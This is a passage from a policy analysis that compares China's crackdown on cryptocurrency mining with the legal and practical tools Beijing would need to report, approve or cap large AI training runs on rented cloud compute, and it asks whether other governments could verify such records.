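Some mines had posed as data centres or cloud businesses to avoid attention. The September notice prohibited this and called for data centre operators to promise not to mine.

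In 2022, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission and the city's planning commission ordered data centre operators to check their sites immediately and stop any cryptocurrency mining they found, whether their own or a customer's. Each operator had to return a stamped pledge by 25 June. The city would record the pledge, and whether the operator kept it, in its public credit system. An operator that broke its pledge could face higher electricity prices and credit penalties.

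This is the closest precedent for making Chinese providers police what their customers compute. It relied on operators to check themselves, which was fairly easy because most Bitcoin miners use machines that can do nothing else. An engineer could recognise these machines by walking through the building. But the engineer couldn't tell much about how Blue Kite, the hypothetical AI customer, was using its 2,000 rented cards by looking at them, because the same cards can train a model or run a chatbot.

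### The Jiangsu scan

Small miners were harder to find from power bills, so the authorities also searched network traffic. A miner explained in The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) that the authorities already knew the internet addresses of the major mining pools, and the three state-owned telecom operators could look up which customers were connecting to those addresses.

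In October 2021 the Jiangsu Communications Administration announced that such a scan had found 4,502 IP addresses involved in mining, with a combined hashrate of more than 10 petahashes (10^16 guesses) per second, according to Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining*. The Block reported that 21% of the addresses were inside government agencies, public schools and enterprises. The machines used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01% of the province's electricity demand, as calculated in Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021).

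These were small operations, averaging about 2.4 kilowatts per address, a quarter of what a server with eight AI chips can draw. All 4,502 addresses together accounted for about as much power as four clusters of the kind that trained DeepSeek-V3. Their outgoing traffic to the pools totaled only 136.77 megabits per second, which a single fast home connection could carry, but the administration could find them because it knew where the traffic was going.

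The scan was less reliable for identifying who was responsible. In neighbouring Zhejiang, a similar search found 4,699 addresses, of which 183 belonged to 78 state-owned entities. Inspectors concluded that 34 of these entities had mined deliberately and 32 had been hijacked by outsiders, Forkast reported. Peking University (2021) investigated machines that higher authorities had flagged and found that malware caused most of the mining. A listed address therefore justified an inspection but did not prove that its owner had broken the ban.

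Miners adapted quickly. The Block found them exchanging advice on reaching foreign mining pools through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's real address and destination. Some made deals with factories whose normal power use was high enough to hide the mining.

The authorities responded by making the monitoring routine. In November 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission told provinces to monitor for cryptocurrency mining and punish it in the server rooms of state bodies, according to a guide from a Guangdong higher-education association. The commission's spokeswoman said it would concentrate on industrial-scale mines and state-owned entities (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). By June 2022 Harbin Engineering University had assigned staff to check its data centre's traffic logs for mining and block it at the firewall.

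### How much mining stopped?

| Date | China's estimated share of world Bitcoin mining | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | Near zero | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

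China's share of Bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, so the campaign did not cause the whole decline from 75.5%. But miners did shut down in mid-2021, and the world's total hashrate fell by 38% in June, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Analysts can estimate that total from Bitcoin's public ledger without knowing where miners are, so miners could not have produced the fall by hiding their locations.

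The country shares are much less certain. The Cambridge researchers rely on a few mining pools that look up the countries of their members' IP addresses and report the totals. These pools accounted for only 32% to 38% of world mining, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* assumes that the rest is distributed in the same way. A Chinese miner who connects through a German server counts as German. Germany and Ireland had noticeable shares in the data even though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

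China's reported hashrate of zero in July and August 2021 is probably too low. By September it was back at 30.47 EH/s, and nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites for that in a month. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) offers a more likely explanation: many miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign servers during the worst of the crackdown and later felt safe enough to use local ones, which are faster and therefore more profitable.

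The latest pool data that Cambridge lists are from January 2022. More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells equipment and services to miners. It combines pool data with data on sales of mining machines and use of the machines' control software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) ranked China third in the world in June 2026, behind the United States and Russia, with about 115 EH/s. Another data firm, CryptoQuant, put China's share at 15% to 20% in late 2025. These figures are imprecise, but they all indicate that a large mining industry operates in China despite the ban.

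China's hashrate has grown even though its share of the world total has fallen. Cambridge's figures imply a world total of about 149 EH/s in January 2021. Even if China had still held its peak share of 75.5% then, it would have had about 113 EH/s, slightly less than Philpot's estimate for 2026. Newer machines make far more guesses per kilowatt-hour, so miners in China probably use much less electricity than before the ban.

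Cheap power helped bring mining back to China. A source at a mining-machine maker, quoted in Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), attributed the rebound to a glut of electricity and computing power after indebted local governments built too many data centres. The share of revenue that the manufacturer Canaan earned in China rose from 2.8% in 2022 to 30.3% in 2024. Canaan says making and selling mining machines is still legal there, so regulators are trying to stop people from using equipment they can lawfully buy.

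Enforcement continues intermittently. In December 2025 a chip executive claimed that a crackdown in Xinjiang had taken 100 EH/s offline, but network data pointed to a loss of about 20 EH/s, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025). Liao and Xia (2026) explain in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* that eight central bodies again told local authorities in February 2026 to find and close existing mines and allow no new ones. Beijing evidently still expected to find mines nearly five years after the first closures.

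### Would the same methods work on AI training?

The Jiangsu method would not find a training run. A miner has to keep contacting a mining pool, so any telecom operator that carries the traffic can identify the miner from the pool's address. Training requires no equivalent outside contact. The cloud provider holds the internal traffic and power readings that could reveal a run, so the communications administration would need the provider's help.

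The ban on mining was also easier to check than a cap on training would be, because it covered all mining. An inspector who found a mining machine didn't need to know how long it had been running or how much it had computed. A cap would allow most training and forbid only what exceeded a limit, so inspectors would have to measure how much computing was done. They also couldn't safely cut the power to a whole building, as Sichuan did, if most of the customers inside were doing lawful work.

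Political support would also be harder to get for a cap on AI training than for the ban on cryptocurrency mining. Beijing regarded mining as a waste of electricity and a financial risk, but it promotes AI and wants more computing power. Local officials improved their energy record by closing mines, whereas enforcing a cap on training could mean restricting a company they had paid to attract. The revival of mining in underused data centres suggests that local interests can weaken even an outright ban.

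Large AI training runs are easier to regulate than mining because they need big sites. A mining machine can work alone in a factory or a flat, so the industry could survive by splitting into thousands of small operations. Large training runs can't easily scatter like that. Their clusters are much more like the big mines that the provinces closed within weeks than the scattered ones they have been chasing since. The mining campaign suggests that Beijing could quickly stop a particular large cluster if it decided to.

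Both Bitcoin miners and AI developers can avoid Chinese restrictions by moving their computing abroad. The US share of Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, partly because the collapse in China's share automatically raised other countries' shares, and partly because miners shipped machines overseas. An AI developer could rent chips from a foreign provider without shipping anything.

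### Phone numbers and real names

China's experience with phone numbers is a better guide to how well real-name registration works than the mining campaign, which did not depend much on customers' names. MIIT rules in force since September 2013 require telecom operators to check and record the identity of anyone who signs up for a phone number.

The rule gave rise to a trade in registered numbers, which fraudsters used to make calls under the sellers' names. In October 2020 the authorities began a national campaign, known as "card cutting", against the sale of phone and bank cards. Two years later, the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law banned the illegal sale, rental and lending of phone cards. Yet in January 2026, more than twelve years after the registration rules took effect, the Ministry of Public Security described an underground industry that still sold phone cards. This is good evidence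 that resale persisted, but it doesn't show how many numbers people sell.

Real-name registration still helps the police, who can ask the registered owner who bought the SIM card. It helps less when cards are cheap and the buyer can throw each one away after a few calls. A developer can't discard the account in the middle of a large training run, so the trade in phone numbers suggests that real-name rules would be easier to evade for small compute customers, including those that each do a small part of a larger job, than for a company that rents a whole cluster under one name.

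## What would a cap require, and would Beijing want one?

A cap on AI training would require more precise powers than the outright ban on cryptocurrency mining did, starting with the powers MIIT already has over the companies it licenses.

Suppose Blue Kite, the hypothetical customer, now wants to rent 10,000 cards as fast as H800s for 30 days. At 10 yuan per card-hour, the rental costs 72 million yuan. Running at 40% of peak speed, the cards could complete a training run of about 10^25 FLOP in that time. To stop that run, MIIT would have to go through Blue Kite's provider.

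### Powers over the provider

Most of the relevant powers come from MIIT's 2017 licensing measures and the State Council's Telecommunications Regulations.

| Power | Basis | Could MIIT lawfully use it to stop Blue Kite's job? |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with managers, public criticism | Billing notice | No. They apply to billing faults and can't compel a shutdown |
| Correction order, warning, fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | Licensing measures, Article 48 | Only if the provider has broken a listed duty |
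| Special conditions in the licence | Licensing measures, Article 13 | Not yet, but MIIT could use them to add a duty |
| Bad and untrustworthy lists | Licensing measures, Articles 37, 42 and 43 | No. Listing usually follows a penalty |
| Suspension of the whole business | Regulations, Articles 69 to 74 | No. It punishes serious cases of specific offences, such as working outside the licence |
| Loss of the licence | Regulations, Article 77 | No. It punishes serious cases of banned content, attacks on networks or fraud in the telecom market |
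| Emergency use of telecom facilities | Regulations, Article 63 | No. It covers disasters and similar emergencies, and needs State Council approval |
| Informal instruction | None | It might work, but it has no legal force |

The cybersecurity and fraud laws also allow regulators to suspend a provider or revoke its licence, but for breaches such as failing to check identities. If Blue Kite registered under its real name and paid its bills, its provider has probably done nothing wrong.

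The Regulations also protect Blue Kite. Article 40 prohibits telecom companies from refusing, delaying or suspending service without a legitimate reason. A provider that does so has to apologise and compensate the customer, and can be fined up to 100,000 yuan if it doesn't. A clear legal limit on training would give the provider a legitimate reason to cut Blue Kite off, but a hint from an official might not.

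MIIT could create part of that limit through the licence. Under Article 13, an annex to each licence can set special requirements for how the company operates, and MIIT can adjust a licence's contents. It could, for example, require large cloud companies to report every customer with more than 5,000 linked cards. Companies must already state in their annual reports how they have complied with such conditions.

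The maximum fine for ignoring the condition would be 30,000 yuan, which the provider would earn back in 18 minutes, since Blue Kite's rental brings in 100,000 yuan an hour. Being put on the bad list would hurt more, because telecom operators must give the list serious weight when they decide whether to supply a company with network access. A company that receives a penalty goes on the list within 30 days and stays there until it has gone a year without another. State ownership doesn't guarantee protection. In January 2019 MIIT published a warning list of 29 companies that included branches of China Unicom and an affiliate of China Telecom.

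MIIT can't create harsher blacklist penalties on its own. Public bodies can use only the measures on the national list of credit penalties unless a law, a regulation or a central policy document allows more, according to the state planning agency's note on the list (NDRC, *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）》的说明*, 2025).

An informal instruction would probably be the fastest way to stop one job. A cloud company that depends on MIIT for its licence would find it hard to refuse a direct request, and it could tell Blue Kite that the cluster needed repairs. The company would also have no formal decision to challenge in court. But officials can only give such an instruction about a job they know of, and a cap has to catch jobs that nobody has told them about.

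### What the rules leave out

China has no legal definition of a large training job. MIIT would have to choose a threshold, set a reference speed for each type of chip, and decide whether restarts, experiments and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

Providers also have no general duty to report large jobs. MIIT could ask about them in the annual report, which covers any "other information" it requires. But companies file that report in the first quarter of the following year, so a run in January might not appear for over a year. Article 25 of the licensing measures requires companies to submit market-monitoring data, which would allow more frequent reports.

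Either route might conflict with MIIT's own customer-data guidelines. The guidelines make an exception for laws and regulations, but it may not cover the licensing measures, which are only ministry rules. The Telecommunications Regulations rank higher, and their Article 25 requires companies to provide cost data and other relevant material on request. But that article is in the part on prices, so using it to collect a list of AI developers would be hard to justify.

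The Regulations do contain one usage threshold. Under Article 33, if a customer's charges suddenly reach five times their average over the previous three months, the telecom company must promptly tell the customer and take appropriate measures. Blue Kite would reach that level if it went from 2,000 cards to 10,000. The rule protects customers from unexpected bills, but it shows that Chinese telecom law already makes companies check a customer's charges against a threshold and act on the result.

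No agency is clearly responsible for limiting training. A cap would affect the work of MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which controls technology exports.

The largest gap is that a condition in a data centre licence doesn't cover developers that train on their own chips, which is probably how most large training happens. To cover them, Beijing would need a law or regulation that applies to anyone who trains a large model or owns a large cluster.

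### Chinese proposals on compute thresholds

The Chinese technology site Laoyaoba reported in 2024 that China's government was considering using computing power to decide which AI systems needed safeguards. No known Chinese rule sets a computing-power threshold for training runs.

Scholars have proposed laws that could contain a cap. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation of a draft by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. DigiChina notes that a few months earlier, the State Council had announced it would work towards an AI law. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster, 2023) highlights two ideas in the draft that would help with a cap. Developers would need permits for activities on a "negative list", and a single National AI Office would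 prevent the rules from fragmenting. The government could put large training runs on the list, but it would need to define "large".

In March 2024, a second group of scholars proposed a law with special supervision for "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. Training compute could be one test for that category. But the draft is also friendly to developers. It would let them train on copyrighted material in most cases, according to CSET's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Neither scholars' draft is law.

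The official documents are mainly about other risks. According to Xinhua (2025), the AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law amendment covered research, infrastructure, ethics, risk monitoring and safety regulation. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, extended oversight to AI agents and open-source models. It also describes penalties for apps that broke rules on labelling AI content. In its 2026 to 2030 plan, MIIT wants to monitor and control AI agents throughout their life cycle, but it doesn't propose a limit on the compute used to train them.

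China's main controls on individual models apply when a company wants to offer one to the public. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) refers to a "release gate" in its title. A release check can keep a finished model off the market, but it can't stop a developer from training it or using it internally.

The closest recent precedent for a reporting duty is in export control. In October 2026 MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, to the list of technologies that companies may export only with permission or not at all. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. They must identify the recipient, country, intended use and expected value.

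A commerce ministry spokesperson said that most of the proposed entries have specific technical criteria. Beijing is therefore willing to write technical limits for AI and to make companies report before the rule is final. But the measure concerns technology leaving the country, so Blue Kite could train a model in China on rented cards without registering anything.

If Beijing did regulate training runs, it might start locally. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese regulators moved from local experiments to national standards for self-driving cars and financial AI. Xiamen already has a system for collecting named customers' daily compute use, so it would be a natural place for a pilot.

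### Reporting above a threshold

Under the mildest design, MIIT would set a threshold of, say, 10^24 FLOP in any 90 days. Providers would combine each customer's accounts by credit code and ask any customer above the threshold about its owners, affiliates, purpose and any subletting. They would send the answers to the communications administration, which would add them to a national register.

Blue Kite's 10,000 cards would pass 10^24 FLOP on the third day. If the provider waited for the monthly bill, the training run would be over before MIIT learned of it. The duty should therefore depend on the compute a customer books as well as the compute it has used. Blue Kite would fill in the form when it signed the contract, and its work would still start on time.

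This would need few staff. A customer needs about 320 H800s for 90 days to reach a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Revenue figures suggest that Chinese customers rented the equivalent of roughly 400,000 H800s in 2025, so at most about 1,250 customers could have been above the threshold at once. If each report took two days of staff time, 1,250 reports a quarter would occupy about 40 people nationwide. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would reduce the maximum to about 125 customers, but Blue Kite would only just exceed it and could avoid it by renting for two fewer days.

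The main drawback for Blue Kite would be disclosing confidential information to its provider, which may also be a competitor. To avoid this, customers could send the sensitive answers directly to the regulator, and the provider could report only the customer's name, card type and card-hours.

Reporting wouldn't limit anything, and a regulator that learned of a dangerous run would still need a legal power to stop it. But reports would show how many large rentals there are, which Beijing would need to know before setting a sensible cap.

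### Approval before a large rental

Under the second design, a provider could not connect more than 5,000 cards for one customer until the customer had an approval number. To get one, Blue Kite would describe the model, the planned compute, its owners and its safety precautions. Officials would approve the run, refuse it or set conditions. The provider would then check from outside that the job roughly matched the application.

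Delay would be the largest cost. If the provider kept the 10,000 cards idle during a four-week review, it would lose 67 million yuan in rent, nearly the value of the contract. A 60-day review, the maximum for a data centre licence, would cost 144 million yuan. The provider could rent the cards to smaller customers in the meantime, but it would then struggle to free all 10,000 on the day Blue Kite received approval.

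The number of applications should be manageable. China had 42 clusters of around 10,000 cards in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026). If every cluster were rented for a new 30-day job each month, officials would receive about 500 applications a year. Many of the clusters probably serve their owners instead, which would lower the total, though smaller clusters above 5,000 cards would add some applications.

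Deciding which applications to approve would be harder, because officials can check whether a customer exists and who owns it, but they can't test a model that nobody has trained yet. Without published grounds for refusal, officials could end up favouring well-connected developers.

A cap would also need a stronger legal basis than a reporting requirement would. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry can't create a new permit requirement on its own. The national legislature or the State Council would have to create it.

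### A quota per customer

The third design would give each customer a compute allowance of, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP a quarter. The provider would check the customer's remaining allowance in a national register before assigning cards, and would report new use every day. The customer would receive warnings as it approached the limit and lose access once it got there.

Blue Kite would use up its quota after about two weeks, with its model half trained. It could save the model and continue next quarter, but unless the provider found another customer, the cards would sit idle for the rest of the 30 days, costing about 37 million yuan. More likely, Blue Kite would plan ahead and rent the compute for the second half through a subsidiary. The quota would therefore have to apply to whole corporate groups, which would require ownership checks that cloud providers don't do today.

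A quota on total use would also restrict a company running a popular chatbot on 10,000 cards. Beijing could exempt inference, but it would then have to distinguish inference from training. Alternatively, it could set the quota high enough for the largest chatbot, but that would let most training runs through.

Quotas and approvals on rented chips would also encourage developers to buy their own, which the biggest developers could do most easily. A strict cap that covered only rentals might hold back young companies without constraining the largest developers.

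### Why Beijing might not want a cap

Beijing is trying to increase its AI compute as fast as it can. MIIT's plan for a sixfold increase, to 9,800 EFLOPS in 2030, calls for building infrastructure somewhat ahead of demand. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Global Times, China is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years and aims to surpass the United States in AI.

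A cap on individual runs wouldn't necessarily conflict with the national target. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days would need only about 0.3% of the 2030 total. A cap would conflict more directly with MIIT's plan for clusters of 100,000 cards. A cluster that size, with cards as fast as H800s, could complete 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Linking so many cards would make much less sense if developers couldn't use them for very large runs.

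Chinese analysts mostly discuss how to make more compute available. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that better infrastructure would ease bottlenecks in training and speed up the commercial use of AI. Wang also thought China was moving from expanding its capacity to using it more efficiently. In People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026), Li Mingyan, an analyst at the consulting firm CIO Manage, described the national computing network as infrastructure for an "intelligent economy" and listed large-model training among its uses.

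Cities that subsidise compute, such as Shanghai and Xiamen, would also be reluctant to turn away the customers they pay to attract.

Rivalry with the United States makes a China-only cap especially unattractive to Beijing. Washington has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) recounts. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents China's draft export controls as part of the same rivalry. If Beijing capped its own developers while American companies continued to train larger models, it would add to the disadvantage the chip controls were meant to create.

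The largest companies would also have a chance to weaken a cap before it took effect. Regulators consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls in July 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The commerce ministry spokesperson later said officials had listened fully to the main companies. The draft controls give near-automatic permission for several activities that companies value, including releasing AI technology as open source and building their own computing centres abroad. It isn't public which of these exceptions the companies asked for.

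The exception for overseas centres could weaken a cap, because a developer that reached its limit in China could build a cluster abroad. Beijing has just proposed making it easier to take the necessary technology there.

### Why it might

A shortage of chips is the most practical reason for Beijing to limit some customers. A quota would be a natural way to reserve scarce chips for favoured developers, hospitals or the military. But rationing would redirect compute instead of reducing the largest training runs. The favoured developers might receive enough chips to train bigger models than before.

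Security is a more plausible reason to limit the runs themselves. The commerce ministry spokesperson warned that AI-driven malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and said the export controls were meant to keep AI always under human control. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. These concerns are serious, but so far Beijing has responded by controlling what leaves the country and what reaches the public.

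Chinese legal scholars take safety seriously but generally do not call for less computing. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays on a possible AI law, opens with an argument for giving safety and development equal weight. The contributors include Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The journal's editors noted that experts still disagreed about the law's aims and specific rules.

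The clearest argument for a cap comes from supporters of a global one. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs because they fear that developers could lose control of the resulting models. They leave open whether governments have the political will to do so. For Beijing, an agreement that also bound American companies would remove the strongest objection to a cap, that it would make China fall behind the United States. The commerce ministry spokesperson said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. That leaves room for talks, but the spokesperson did not offer to cap compute.

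Beijing is therefore more likely to require reports than to impose a cap. Reports would be useful for subsidies, planning and security, and wouldn't slow anyone down. A quota could follow if chips became much scarcer. Beijing would probably cap compute to limit model size only after a serious accident or as part of a deal with Washington.

### Could another government rely on the records?

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and Beijing offered its cloud providers' records as evidence. If the records were genuine and complete, American officials could see who had rented large clusters and calculate the most training each customer could have done on them. They could then ask about the few customers with enough cards to break the agreement.

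Rental records are good for identifying where a large run could have taken place, but they can't prove that nobody in China broke the cap. A developer might have used its own chips, a cluster missing from the records, or machines abroad.

National compute totals wouldn't reveal a hidden cluster capable of completing such a run in 90 days, because it would equal only about a week's growth in China's AI compute at the pace of summer 2026.

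Another problem is that other countries would have to trust China's records. When MIIT checks a cloud company's records for its own purposes, it has a reason to find mistakes, but under an international agreement Beijing would be collecting evidence about its own compliance. It also owns two of the largest providers, China Mobile and China Telecom. If it wanted to hide a military training run, it could order a provider to leave the run out of its records.

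Al Ramiah and colleagues separate three parts of a working system: setting the rules, enforcing them, and independently verifying that people complied. They compare this to income tax, where the tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for cheating. China's identity checks and licences could help with enforcement, but Beijing has set no limit on training compute and offers no independent audit that a foreign government could trust.

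Their proposed audits include reviews of computing logs and of the chip supply chain. The supply-chain reviews would make the log reviews much more credible. If inspectors knew from factory and import records how many AI chips had reached a provider, they could check whether its billing records and internal use accounted for all of them. They would also want to track individual chips from owner to owner, because a provider could otherwise falsely report some as broken or sold and move them to a secret site. Smuggled chips would remain a weakness because they don't appear in import records.

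Inspectors would need some measurements that the provider couldn't edit. They could install and seal their own power meters, like those Kimpson and colleagues simulated, if the method proved to work in a real data centre. But meters would help only at sites the inspectors know about.

Chinese law would restrict more intrusive checks. Article 65 of the Telecommunications Regulations allows only the police, state security agencies and prosecutors to inspect the content of communications, and only for national security or criminal cases. Foreign inspectors who wanted to read training code or open saved models might need a change in the law as well as Beijing's consent. Beijing would have to let them visit sites, install meters and see original logs, and providers would have to keep those logs for much longer than any current rule clearly requires.

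China would presumably expect the same from the United States. But the American government has no general real-name system for cloud customers, so Chinese inspectors there couldn't start from a set of verified names, as American inspectors could in China.
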